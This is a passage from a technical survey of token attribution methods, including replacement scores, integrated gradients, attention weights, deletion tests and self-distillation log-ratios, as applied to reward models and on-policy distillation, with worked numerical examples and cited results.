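Kim and colleagues leave the model unchanged and replace the token with plausible alternatives. They use BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps, to predict which words could fill the token's position, then average the classifier's probabilities over these words, weighted by the probability BERT assigns to each. In the bleach example, suppose BERT predicts "never" with 60% probability, "not" with 30% and "perfectly" with 10%. The average reward is 0.6 × 2.1 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.1 × (−3.0) = 1.56. Subtracting this from the original reward of 2.0 gives "not" a score of 0.44.

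On film reviews, using fluent replacements instead of padding reduced the average score of words that people had labelled neutral from 0.175 to 0.053. In a review that called a film a bit disappointing, "bit" softens the criticism compared with likely alternatives such as "very", and only the fluent replacements gave it a score against the negative verdict.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found a serious flaw. BERT's suggestions include the original word. If BERT gives that word a probability p, the average consists of p times the original score plus (1 − p) times the average score of the alternatives. Subtracting it from the original score leaves

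token score = (1 − p) × (original score − average score of the alternatives).

In "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 97.9%, so all the alternatives share the remaining 2.1%. Even if every alternative lowered the classifier's score by 0.8, "stepping" would get an importance of only 0.017. (Kim and colleagues compare logarithms of odds instead of probabilities, but the effect is the same.) Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's final weights with random numbers three times, and the importance of words that BERT predicts this confidently stayed close to zero, so the missing colour reflects BERT's confidence rather than anything about the classifier.

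Dividing by 1 − p would remove the problem, as it does for the counterfactual token value in Cheng and colleagues' sampling experiments, but the score would then depend on unlikely alternatives. After "stepping" itself, BERT's most likely words for that position are "rolling" and "casting", which make little sense in the sentence.

Pham and colleagues also doubt that fluent replacement beats simple deletion. Kim and colleagues had tested their highlights by replacing the highlighted words with BERT's suggestions, which favours highlights made by replacement. When Pham and colleagues deleted the words instead, which favours highlights made by deletion, those highlights did best. To avoid both biases, they removed the highlighted words from all the training texts and trained new classifiers. Better highlights should make the new classifiers less accurate, because more useful information has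 been removed. After 10% of the words were removed, the new classifiers' accuracy was 74.59% with deletion-based highlights and 76.22% with replacement-based ones, so deletion had a small but statistically significant advantage. With more words removed, there was no significant difference.

One reason is that removing a single word barely harms these classifiers. LIME removes half the words on average, and fluent replacement did consistently improve its results in the retraining tests, though not its agreement with human annotations. Shapley values handle repeated words better than single removal does, but they also depend on texts with many tokens missing. The reward model has never seen such texts, so damaged text should affect Shapley values more than single removal. The evidence on replacement all comes from text classifiers, and reward models might be more sensitive to damaged text because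 they judge style as well as content.

Cao and colleagues say a better way to score a subset is to keep its tokens fixed, let the student write the rest many times, and average the rewards. They fill the gaps with blank spaces instead, and list as a limitation their assumption that a reward model can score such partial text meaningfully. Sampling for every subset would take far too much computation, but checking a doubtful pair of words takes only a few fluent sentences. For "safe and harmless", one could score "The product is safe and popular", "The product is popular and harmless" and "The product is popular and cheap" alongside the original. If only the last sentence gets a lower reward, the reward depends on the two words jointly, even though replacing either one alone doesn't change it.

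## Gradient and attention highlights under deletion tests

Removing tokens one at a time is slow. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports how long several methods took to score the tokens of a film review with Llama-3.1-8B. Blanking out the tokens' internal representations one by one took 45 seconds per review, a simple gradient method took 0.6 seconds, and reading the model's attention weights took 0.3 seconds. To check the fast scores, researchers mostly remove tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones.

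### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

P2T, the method for maths solutions in the previous section, multiplies the gradient by the difference between a token's embedding and a null embedding. If the null embedding consists of zeros, this becomes gradient times input:

token score = Σ x · ∂F/∂x,

where F is the model's output and the sum runs over the numbers x in the token's embedding. As with P2T, the estimate fails when the output is flat at the real text and steep elsewhere.

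Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a remedy in 2017 called integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline text b, often all zeros or padding, and moves every embedding gradually from the baseline to the real text, collecting gradients on the way:

token score = Σ (x − b) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x dα.

In practice, one averages the gradient over a few values of α. On the steep curve from the previous section, the reward rose by 0.99 between the null token and the real one, but gradient times input gave only 0.07. At four evenly spaced points between them, the gradients are 0.22, 1.73, 1.73 and 0.22, which average 0.98. With enough points, the scores of all the tokens add up to the output for the real text minus the output for the baseline.

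Integrated gradients also handle repetition better than gradient times input. The reward model described earlier gives 1.0 to any response containing "safe" or "harmless". Suppose u and v run from 0 to 1 as the two words appear, and the reward is u + v − uv. In the full text, the gradient for u is 1 − v, which is zero, and the same holds for v. Gradient times input therefore gives both words a score of zero, as single removal does. Along the integration path, where u = v = α, each gradient is 1 − α, which averages 0.5, so each word gets half the reward, as with Shapley values. But the embeddings partway along the path belong to no token, so the model's output for them may mean little. The choice of baseline also affects the scores, much as the choice of replacement token does.

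### Attention weights

At each position, a transformer gathers information from the tokens so far. It compares a query vector q from the current position with a key vector k from each token, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

weight = softmax(q · k / √d),

where d is the length of the vectors. Each token also has a value vector, and the output is the sum of these vectors multiplied by their weights. One such calculation is called a head, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them in 32 layers. The weights cost almost nothing to display because the model computes them anyway.

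A token can have a large attention weight but little effect on the reward. Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their value vectors would raise the reward by 0.1 and 2.0 at full weight. The tokens then contribute 0.07 and 0.60, so the one with less attention has a much larger effect. In later layers, the internal state at a token also contains information from earlier tokens, so a head that attends to a full stop may be using information from the sentence before it.

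*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) recounts the dispute over attention highlights. In 2019 Jain and Wallace reported that attention often correlated weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different attention weights could produce similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one means by an explanation and how one tests it.

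### Dividing a reward by attention

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and Holt, 2024) is an early paper that uses attention to divide a preference score among tokens. Its method, Attention Based Credit, gives each token a share of the reward in proportion to the attention it gets in the reward model. If a response has a reward of 2.0 and its three tokens get 50%, 30% and 20% of the attention, their scores are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. It is hard to say who first had the general idea of dividing up a preference. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) divides the credit for a preferred behaviour using a model of the environment to estimate how important each state was.

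These weights come from the computation that produced the judgement, unlike the prefix scores in RED. But attention weights are never negative, so in a response with a positive reward every token counts in its favour, including any mistakes. Only differences in reward matter to a reward model's training, so subtracting 3 from all its rewards would not change any preference. It would, however, lower this response's reward from 2.0 to −1.0, and all three tokens would then count against it.

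Chan and colleagues prove that their division of the reward is equivalent to potential-based shaping. As with RED, this equivalence is no evidence that the shares are meaningful. They report faster and more stable training, but *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also concludes that spreading the reward evenly over the response can make training more robust. An even spread favours no token, so some of the benefit may come from having a reward at every token, regardless of which tokens get the most.

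Later researchers mostly took their token rewards from other sources, such as the prefix scores and Shapley values in the previous sections. When Koo and colleagues added attention scores to their mixture, win rates fell. *Beyond Imitation* scores tokens by comparing a fine-tuned model with an earlier checkpoint of itself, and these scores can be negative. In the paper's coloured example, a maths solution wrongly multiplies 5 by 2.2, and the "2" before the decimal point gets a low score.

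### How a deletion test works

A deletion test removes tokens in order of their scores, highest first, and records the output after each step. If the highlight is faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with a blank text and restores the tokens in the same order, so the output should rise quickly.

Suppose a classifier gives "A dull and lifeless film" a 95% probability of being negative. Deleting "dull" lowers the probability to 85%, deleting "lifeless" lowers it to 80%, and deleting both lowers it to 50%. The other words have no effect. One method ranks the words as "lifeless", "dull", "a", "and", "film". Another ranks them as "film", "dull", "a", "lifeless", "and".

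| Words removed or restored | Deletion, first method | Deletion, second method | Insertion, first method | Insertion, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 85% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 85% | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 85% | 95% | 80% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 95% | 95% |

The first method does better on both tests. Over the five steps, its deletion curve averages 56%, compared with 73% for the second method, and its insertion curve averages 93%, compared with 80%.

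Two shorter tests each use a single point on these curves. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output after removing the top few tokens, and sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those tokens. For the top two words, the first method has a comprehensiveness of 45 points and an ideal sufficiency of 0, because "lifeless" and "dull" alone are enough to maintain the output. The second method has a comprehensiveness of 10 and a sufficiency of 15.

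### Film reviews and yes-or-no questions

Huang and Chan ran deletion tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using film reviews from IMDb, shorter review sentences from SST2, and BoolQ, where the model answers a yes-or-no question about a passage. They removed 5% of the tokens at each step and measured how often the model's answer flipped. The deletion score in the table is the area under the curve of flip rate against tokens removed, so higher is better. "Value zeroing" is the slow method that blanks out one token at a time, and "attention" means the weights in the last layer.

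| Method | Llama, IMDb | Llama, SST2 | Llama, BoolQ | Mistral, IMDb | Mistral, SST2 | Mistral, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 | 0.272 | 0.355 | 0.278 |
| Gradient times input | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.296 | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.302 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.282 | 0.285 | 0.173 | 0.301 | 0.281 |
| Value zeroing | 0.262 | 0.346 | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.349 | 0.258 |
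| Random scores | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 | 0.189 | 0.290 | 0.234 |

Attention did well on film reviews, despite its poor reputation. Integrated gradients did worse than random scores in three of the four review columns. The order reversed on BoolQ, where both gradient methods beat attention, though integrated gradients did so only narrowly with Mistral. A highlighting method that passes on one task may therefore fail on another with the same model.

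Integrated gradients did better on the insertion test, where a lower figure is better. Its averages over the three datasets were 0.153 for Llama and 0.152 for Mistral, compared with 0.213 and 0.224 for random scores. The top tokens are evidently enough to restore the answer, even where removing them seldom changes it. Reviews often repeat the same opinion, which would explain both results.

### Why deletion favours deletion

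Value zeroing had the best average deletion score with Llama and the second best with Mistral. Huang and Chan note that it should in theory be unbeatable if the test measures the change in probability, because the method measures the same thing. (They measured flips instead, which weakens this advantage.)

In the classifier example, removing "lifeless" alone lowers the probability by 15 points and removing "dull" alone lowers it by 10, so single removal scores the words 15 and 10. The deletion test then removes "lifeless" first, and the probability falls by exactly 15 points. No other ranking can do better at this step, because single removal has already measured the effect of every possible first deletion. A gradient method lacks this advantage because it uses the effect of a tiny change to predict what removing a word would do.

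The guarantee holds only for the first step. With "safe and harmless", single removal scores both words zero and may rank them below everything else. Integrated gradients would rank them first and do better than single removal on the deletion test.

Other tests also favour methods that change the text in the same way they do, as Pham and colleagues found with fluent replacement. Shilpika and colleagues score a prompt token by comparing the response's probability with its average over every token that could take that place. When they tested this score by replacing tokens, it did better than five other methods, or about as well, in most cases. But this test favours a score that is itself based on replacement, and they used only seven prompts. They acknowledge that results depend on how one deletes a token. A fairer comparison would remove tokens in several ways and check whether the same method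 still does best.

### When random colours win

A deletion test uses only the order of the scores, but a heat-map also shows their strength. An earlier test used the strength too, by keeping each token with a probability equal to its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. Huang and Chan found that this test favours methods that give high scores in general. On IMDb with Llama, it kept 80 words on average with random scores and 18 with integrated gradients. Random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency (measured so that higher is better), compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients, and beat every method in the comparison except Huang and Chan's own.

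They correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the text. If three tokens score 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, the test keeps 37% of them on average. Taking square roots gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keeps 53% without changing the tokens' ranking. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%.

With this correction, random scores had the worst average sufficiency on both models. Comprehensiveness still separated the methods poorly. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, random scores averaged 0.377 over five datasets, compared with 0.366 for integrated gradients, 0.372 for gradient times input and 0.416 for attention. In the main experiments, the methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs that much context or the methods rank their top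 tokens in the wrong order. Either would be a problem for a display that marks only the top few tokens.

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, multiplies attention weights by the value vectors and by the gradient, so a token's score depends on what a head does with it as well as how much attention it gets. In a negative review with the phrase "very little positive", Grad-ELLM marks the whole phrase, while other methods tend to mark "positive" or a word nearby. It had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models. However, Huang and Chan chose how many layers to combine for each dataset and model using the same measure they report, an advantage the other methods didn't have. On one of the two smaller models, the lead also comes entirely from the BoolQ dataset, without which Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 and attention 0.57.

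### Learning which heads to trust

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) starts from the observation that attention heads do different jobs. In its example, Phi-3.5-mini reads a report on an American football game and answers a question about how long a kicker's shortest field goal was. One head attends to "27", "21" and "25", the distances the model mentions in its answer. Two others attend to apparently unrelated words. Averaging all the heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

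AT2 gives each attention head a coefficient. Suppose one head gives "21" a weight of 0.6 and "the" a weight of 0, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Averaged across the two heads, "21" scores 0.35 and "the" scores 0.45, so "the" ranks higher. With coefficients of 1 and 0.1, the weighted sums are 0.61 and 0.09, and "21" ranks higher.

AT2 learns the coefficients by removing random halves of the input and finding the combination of attention heads that best predicts the probability of the original response after each removal. Training takes 2,000 texts with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new text then takes less than half the time of a single run.

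Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries, questions about documents and reasoning problems, with 400 examples from each dataset. They measured how much less probable the response became when they removed the five highest-scored sources, which were either tokens or sentences. They also removed random sets of sources and checked whether the scores predicted which removals lowered the probability most, which tests the whole heat-map and not just the highest scores. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient method. It did about as well as a method that fits a separate model to each text using many removals. Averaged attention did very poorly with Phi-3.5-mini.

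Cohen-Wang and colleagues both train and evaluate AT2 on removals, which gives it the same advantage as value zeroing. But AT2 predicted the effects of removals on new texts, and it did nearly as well when its training texts came from a different dataset. Attention weights therefore contain information about which tokens matter, even when averaging them obscures it. The useful heads are mostly in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but are spread more evenly in Llama-3.1-8B, so each new model needs its own coefficients.

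### Top tokens and all tokens

A method's strongest scores can be right even when the rest are unreliable. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model's reasoning changes when the user suggests an answer. The model reads about a moral conflict and decides whether the writer is in the wrong. In half the cases, the user first says they think the writer is in the wrong. Im and colleagues trained a small module that changes the model's internal state at each token to imitate the effect of adding or removing this remark. They then used integrated gradients to score how much each change contributed. Their baseline, the unchanged model, is an unusually natural one.

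To check the integrated gradients scores, they cancelled one change at a time and measured the effect. In each text they tested the five changes with the strongest scores and five chosen at random. The median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. Ranking the changes by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so integrated gradients predicted the effects better than size did. RelP, another gradient method, gave 0.18 and 0.16.

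When Im and colleagues included every token in ten randomly chosen texts, the correlation was lower. They suspect that most tokens have scores close to zero, where noise can easily change the order. Half of their original sample had extreme scores, which are easier to rank. A reader of a fully coloured text sees every token, so the lower correlation applies, and showing only the strongest scores would be safer.

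Those strongest scores often fell on line breaks, indentation and the words of the question. In Gemma, 29.5% of the four-space indents were in the top 5% of scores. Further interventions inside the original models confirmed that these positions carry part of the suggestion's influence. But the study scores changes to internal states, so a high score on an indent doesn't mean that deleting the indent from the text would have the same effect.

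### Applying the tests to reward models

All these tests used language models that write text or answer questions, not reward models. The calculations are easy to apply to reward models, because a reward model is usually a language model with a different final layer, and its output is a single number whose gradient can be computed directly. One could also train AT2's coefficients on the drop in reward after removing random tokens from responses.

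The methods' rankings changed between film reviews (IMDb) and BoolQ even for the same model, so doing well on IMDb is not a good reason to choose a method for a reward model. A reward model may also give a lower score to any damaged response, so deletion tests need to be compared with random removal.

Preference pairs can be used to test highlights. Suppose a reward model gives the preferred response 2.0 and the other response 0.5. One removes tokens from the preferred response, starting with the most highlighted, until its reward falls below 0.5 and the model changes its choice. One then repeats this with tokens chosen at random. If the choice changes after removing 5% of the response in highlighted order but only after removing 30% at random, the judgement depends much more on the highlighted tokens than on the rest. Attention-based credit could easily fail this test, since some of the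 most attended tokens may be mistakes in the response, and removing those would raise the reward.

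## A teacher shown extra feedback: highlights in self-distillation

A deletion test alters the response and keeps the prompt fixed. Self-distillation with feedback keeps the response fixed and alters the prompt. The model recomputes the probability of every token in its old answer but doesn't write a new one, as *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) points out. The token score is

log p(token | prompt, feedback, earlier tokens) − log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens).

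If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 2% to 0.1%, the token scores −3.0. DPO's log-ratio compares two models on the same prompt, but this score compares one model with and without the feedback in its prompt, so every nonzero score comes from the added text. The score may reflect that text's phrasing, format or instructions rather than its criticism.

### The equals sign in FizzBuzz

FizzBuzz is a beginner's programming exercise in which the program lists the numbers from 1 to n, but writes "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. Gensyn gave this task to Qwen3-1.7B and scored a faulty program as if the model had written it. Line 4 of the program begins "if i % 3 = 0", but a comparison in Python needs two equals signs, so the program won't run.

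For the second prompt, Gensyn repeated the task, told the model that line 4 of its code had a syntax error, and added "Maybe you meant '=='?" Most tokens kept nearly the same probability, and the largest changes were around the faulty "=". The probability of some correct tokens also fell, but by much less.

The highlight is in the right place, but the hint had already named both the line and the correction, so the example doesn't show that the model can find a bug. As with DPO's log-ratio, the bug could also have stayed uncoloured if the model had already given it a very low probability. To test whether the scores follow the feedback even when it is wrong, Gensyn could have said the bug was in line 6, which is correct, and checked whether line 6 turned red.

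The sign of the score also depends on the task in the prompt. Gensyn asked for a corrected solution, which makes "=" less probable. If the prompt had introduced the code as an example of this error, the same information about line 4 would probably have made "=" more probable and turned it green.

In Gensyn's other example, the model correctly integrates x and puts ½x² + C in a box, and Gensyn asks for the same answer inside XML tags. The scores peak where the model should have switched to the tags. Someone who saw the colours but not the feedback might think the formula was wrong.

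### The form of the feedback

Gensyn then compared two kinds of feedback on maths problems, with Qwen3-1.7B as the solver. In one version, a larger critic model, QwQ-32B, read the solver's answer and a reference solution, copied the solver's correct steps, and replaced the first wrong step with a correct one in the same style. In the other, the prompt just contained the reference solution. Gensyn trained on 282 problems, tested on 30, and sampled 12 answers to each test problem.

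| Training | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct | At least one answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no feedback | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
| Step-by-step feedback | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

Step-by-step feedback leads the reference solution by four problems in the third column and one in the last. Gensyn also picked the best checkpoint for each figure separately, using the same 30 problems, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

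The token scores differ more clearly. On an answer with one wrong step, step-by-step feedback produced positive scores for the steps before the error and a sharp cluster of negative scores at the error. The reference solution produced negative scores for almost the whole answer, and for almost all of a correct answer too. The reference solution used different notation and wording, so the solver's phrasing became less probable even where the mathematics agreed. When the solver's whole approach was wrong, the critic had little to copy and wrote a full solution, and the two kinds of feedback produced similar scores.

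Gensyn also changed the wording while keeping the critic's judgement the same. When the critic quoted a wrong step in full and then corrected it, the scores became overwhelmingly positive. When it approved a correct answer with remarks like "This step is correct" but didn't repeat the steps, the scores all became negative.

Gensyn hypothesizes that the model is copying from the feedback. Some attention heads, called induction heads, match the current words to an earlier occurrence and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If the feedback contains "7 × 6 = 48" followed by a correction, the model may still assign "48" a higher probability after "7 × 6 =" than it would without the feedback. Switching off these heads would test the explanation. If the hypothesis is right, FizzBuzz worked partly because the second prompt described the faulty line without quoting it.

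A green step may therefore show only that the feedback contains the same words. *AVSD* (2026) likewise gives examples where different kinds of added information promote or suppress the same token. The highlight depends on the feedback's wording as well as its judgement, so a reader needs to see the feedback next to the colours.

The judgement can also be wrong. In one of Gensyn's examples, the solver must find how many solutions the equation 2x + 3y = 763 has. It correctly answers that there are infinitely many integer solutions. The reference answer is 127, which counts only non-negative integer solutions, but the problem doesn't state that restriction. The critic marks step 4 as wrong for ignoring the restriction, yet marks step 5, which concludes that there are infinitely many solutions, as correct. Red tokens in step 4 would match the critic's feedback, even though the solver made no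 mistake there.

### Do correct answers score higher?

Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, start from an ideal case in which the added information is the outcome itself. The token score is then the log-probability of the token given that the answer will be correct, minus its log-probability given that the answer will be wrong. If both probabilities come from one consistent forecast, Bayes' rule gives

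score = log-odds of success after the token − log-odds of success before it.

For example, if half of all continuations succeed and a token with a probability of 30% raises the success rate to 80%, the token appears in 0.3 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 48% of the successful continuations and 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 12% of the failed ones. Its score is log(48/12) = 1.39, which is also the change in log-odds when the odds of success rise from even to 4 to 1. Highlights based on such scores would mark the tokens that change the answer's chance of success.

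Real feedback may differ from the text it is compared with in format, length and the values it reveals, so this result isn't guaranteed. For each answer to a set of maths problems, Nguyen and colleagues had a separate model write a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one. They scored each token in the answer by comparing its probability given each explanation, then averaged the scores over each answer to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. With the open model gpt-oss-20b, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher average than a randomly chosen incorrect one only 50.5% of the time. A separate judge model with the same information picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the feedback was evidently informative, even though the token probabilities barely reflected it.

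The method worked much better on biology questions, where the only added information was the correct answer. Qwen3-8B's scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 81% to 92% of the time, and training on those scores raised accuracy by 27 to 28 percentage points. On AIME, adding token scores to the training reduced accuracy from 64.2% to between 24.2% and 33.9%.

Nguyen and colleagues infer that scores which fail to separate whole answers can't be right for single tokens either. This inference is slightly too strong, since a few large scores on unimportant words could outweigh many accurate small ones. But large scores are the ones a reader notices. In a separate analysis, the 10% of tokens where the model was least certain what to write received 57% to 71% of the total score, ignoring signs, so a heat-map of these scores would mostly show where the model was uncertain.

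The boundary between red and green is also doubtful. When Nguyen and colleagues compared the helpful explanation with no feedback, the average score was −0.033 for correct answers and −0.050 for incorrect ones. Negative averages are normal, as with DPO, because the student wrote the text without the feedback.

One remedy is to subtract from each token's score the average score of all possible next tokens, weighted by the student's probabilities. For example, if the student gives three tokens 60%, 30% and 10%, and the feedback changes these to 57%, 42% and 1%, the first token scores −0.05. The weighted average is −0.16, so the token's adjusted score is 0.11, and it changes from red to green even though the model and the feedback are the same.

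Some of the highlighting may have little to do with the problem at hand. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments by Ichihara and colleagues in which self-distillation kept much of its benefit when the feedback was a worked solution to a different problem, even a deliberately corrupted one. To check for this effect, one could repeat the highlighting calculation with feedback on an unrelated problem. If a token stays highlighted, the cause is probably the presence of feedback or its style.

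### Peaks in comments

Gensyn planted one error and named it in the hint. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* (ICML 2026) analyses code-generation tasks more broadly and finds the position where the predictions with and without feedback differ most. In 45% to 71% of cases, this position was unrelated to the program's logic, often falling in a comment or a docstring (a description of the code for human readers). The token there counted as the main cause of the failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases.

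The peaks may carry some information even though these figures are low. Many programs fail because the whole approach is wrong, so no single token is to blame. If a 300-token program has one decisive token, a random guess finds it 0.3% of the time, so even 1.1% may be better than chance. Still, the darkest token is the bug less than one time in ten.

The study also measures disagreement by KL divergence, which covers every possible next token, while the log-ratio covers only the token the student wrote. If that token has a probability of 50% with or without feedback, its log-ratio is zero. But the KL divergence is large if the other 50% goes mostly to one alternative without feedback and mostly to another with it. The two measures could therefore highlight different tokens in the same program.

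The peaks can still affect what comes next. When the teacher wrote the rest of the program from the peak, 13.3% of the programs were correct. When the researchers replaced only the peak token with the teacher's preferred token and let the student continue, 9.9% were correct. A change in a comment could plausibly have this effect, because a model that has written "sort the list first" will usually go on to write code that sorts. The student would also sometimes succeed by trying again from the same position, so a fair estimate of the token's effect would subtract that success rate.

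A highlighted comment is therefore a poor guide to where a bug is, but it may mark a point where the rest of the program could have been written differently. The paper suggests that this influence on later text, more than correcting single tokens accurately, may explain why self-distillation can train better students than GRPO.

### Helpful at one token, harmful at the next

*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a teacher's guidance leads towards correct answers. The students were Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The teachers were either larger models or the student itself with example solutions in its prompt. In one illustration, the teacher and student disagree at four points in a reasoning problem, but some of these disagreements are only about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4".

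At many positions, the researchers estimated each likely next token's chance of success by sampling the student's continuations, much as Cheng and colleagues did, aiming for 100 samples per token. They then compared two sets of changes to the logits at that position:

- the ideal change, which is the token's probability × (its chance of success − the average chance),
- the teacher's change, which is the token's probability × (its log-ratio − the average log-ratio).

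Both averages are weighted by the student's probabilities. The gradient alignment score is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of changes. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Here is an invented example with three tokens:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Chance of success | Ideal change | Teacher's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
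| A | 50% | 60% | 80% | 0.120 | 0.170 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 40% | −0.048 | −0.282 |
| C | 20% | 30% | 20% | −0.072 | 0.113 |

The alignment is 0.50. The teacher is right to raise A and lower B, but it also raises C, the worst choice.

On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, the average alignment was only about 0.03 for both students, with a standard deviation between 0.83 and 0.91. Just over half of the positions were above zero. Within a single answer, the guidance often switched between helpful and harmful from one token to the next.

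Part of this alternation may come from the measure itself. Where only two next tokens are likely, raising the probability of one lowers the other's, so the alignment is close to either 1 or −1. This happens even if the two tokens lead to success 80% and 81% of the time, a difference too small to detect with 100 samples of each. When Armandpour and colleagues gave more weight to positions where the choice of token mattered more, the average alignment rose to about 0.1 on incorrect answers but stayed between 0.01 and 0.05 on correct ones. The guidance seems more useful when the student is going wrong, though it is still far from ideal.

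Within an answer, the correlation between the size of a disagreement and alignment was below 0.05, so following the teacher is hardly more likely to help at a dark token than at a pale one. The form of the added solution may also matter. With a summary instead of the full text, average alignment on BoolQ rose from 0.028 to 0.050 for the larger student and fell from 0.047 to 0.041 for the smaller one, but the margins of error are 0.02 to 0.03.

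### Tokens that students learn from

Another way to find the important tokens is to train the student on only some tokens and see how much it learns. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) did this in *TIP* with larger models as teachers, so their scores don't depend on added feedback. They sorted tokens by the student's entropy, which is low when the student is confident, and by its divergence from the teacher. Confident tokens with high divergence made up only 3% to 15% of all tokens. In their examples, these included an arithmetic error and a variable that the student should have replaced with a number.

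Training a Qwen3-4B student on fewer than 10% of the tokens, chosen from this group, gave 76.1% accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 76.7% for all tokens. Entropy alone would miss such tokens, since it is low whether the student is confidently right or confidently wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore scale entropy h and divergence d from 0 to 1 and combine them:

importance = h + d − hd.

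A confident error with an entropy of 0.1 and a divergence of 0.8 scores 0.82, while a token low on both measures scores near zero.

A small selection of tokens can evidently work well without picking out special ones, so nearly matching full training is limited evidence that a method has found them. In *DIAL-OPD* (2026), a Qwen3-0.6B student reached 38.4% accuracy when trained on a random 80% of the tokens and 30.2% when trained on all of them. In another experiment, with a teacher and student of equal size, training on 10% of the tokens nearly matched full training.

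Xu and colleagues' ranking identifies tokens that are useful for training. Their better evidence comes from training separately on the top and bottom halves of the ranking, which contain equal numbers of tokens. On AIME 2024, their Qwen3 student reached 25.7% accuracy after training on the top half and 15.5% after training on the bottom half. For a Llama student, the figures were 26.0% and 17.2%.

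But a token's usefulness for training also depends on how the training works. *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026) selects tokens partly by how noisy their updates would be, and in some settings matches or exceeds full training with 0.1% to 1% of the tokens. A token where the teacher gives good advice can therefore rank low because its update is noisy. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* attributes the gains from on-policy distillation mainly to suppressing improbable tokens and finds substantial noise in the teacher's guidance. *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (2026) finds that uncertainty and disagreement at a token are weak signs of whether the teacher's alternative is a viable continuation. A heat-map of training importance would show where this student can learn from this teacher, not what the teacher's judgement depends on.

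### Written safety instructions

Most of this evidence comes from code and mathematics, where feedback concerns errors more than values. Some trainers instead give the teacher written principles for the model's behaviour, such as a safety policy in *PolicyAlign* (2026) or a constitution in *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026). *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reports how strongly such a teacher disagrees with the student at each token.

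They had Qwen3-0.6B respond to 500 harmful requests, then recomputed its predictions with a safety instruction in the prompt. The disagreement between the two sets of predictions peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was especially large at openings such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", but also at formatting such as "Title" and the asterisks that begin bold text. They measured the disagreement with symmetric KL divergence, which shows its size but not whether the instruction made the written token more or less probable.

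"Sure" is a sensible highlight because a response that starts this way usually goes on to comply. The dangerous instructions after it are pale, possibly because even a teacher with safety instructions may predict that a response will continue to comply once it has begun. *EOPSA* (2026) describes this problem, in which the teacher's guidance collapses late in a response that began unsafely. The most harmful sentence may therefore have little colour even if the teacher would rate it as unsafe.

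The formatting tokens may reflect a difference in style, since refusals rarely need a title or bold text. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* reports that a constitution made the teacher's responses much shorter, more cautious and less varied, so a token could also stand out because it belongs to a long answer. A prompt that asks only for a short, plain reply could test this. Tokens that stand out just as strongly under that prompt probably don't stand out for safety reasons.

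The wording of the instruction also matters. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 versions that differed in strength, length, framing, specificity and style. They trained three models with three of these versions, which had turned unsafe responses into safe ones for between 9% and 78% of the harmful requests. For each model, the version that did this most often also produced the safest student. With the least effective version, a harmful response might get hardly any colour because the instruction has little effect on the model, even though the principle behind it is just as strict.

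## Highlights compared with human judgements

If a response is a single token, the teacher's whole score belongs to that token, so no highlighting method is needed to divide it. Any gap between the score and people's opinion of the word therefore comes from the teacher. Single-token responses show how closely the teacher's judgements resemble human ones, which helps in deciding what to expect from highlights in longer responses.

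### One-word answers

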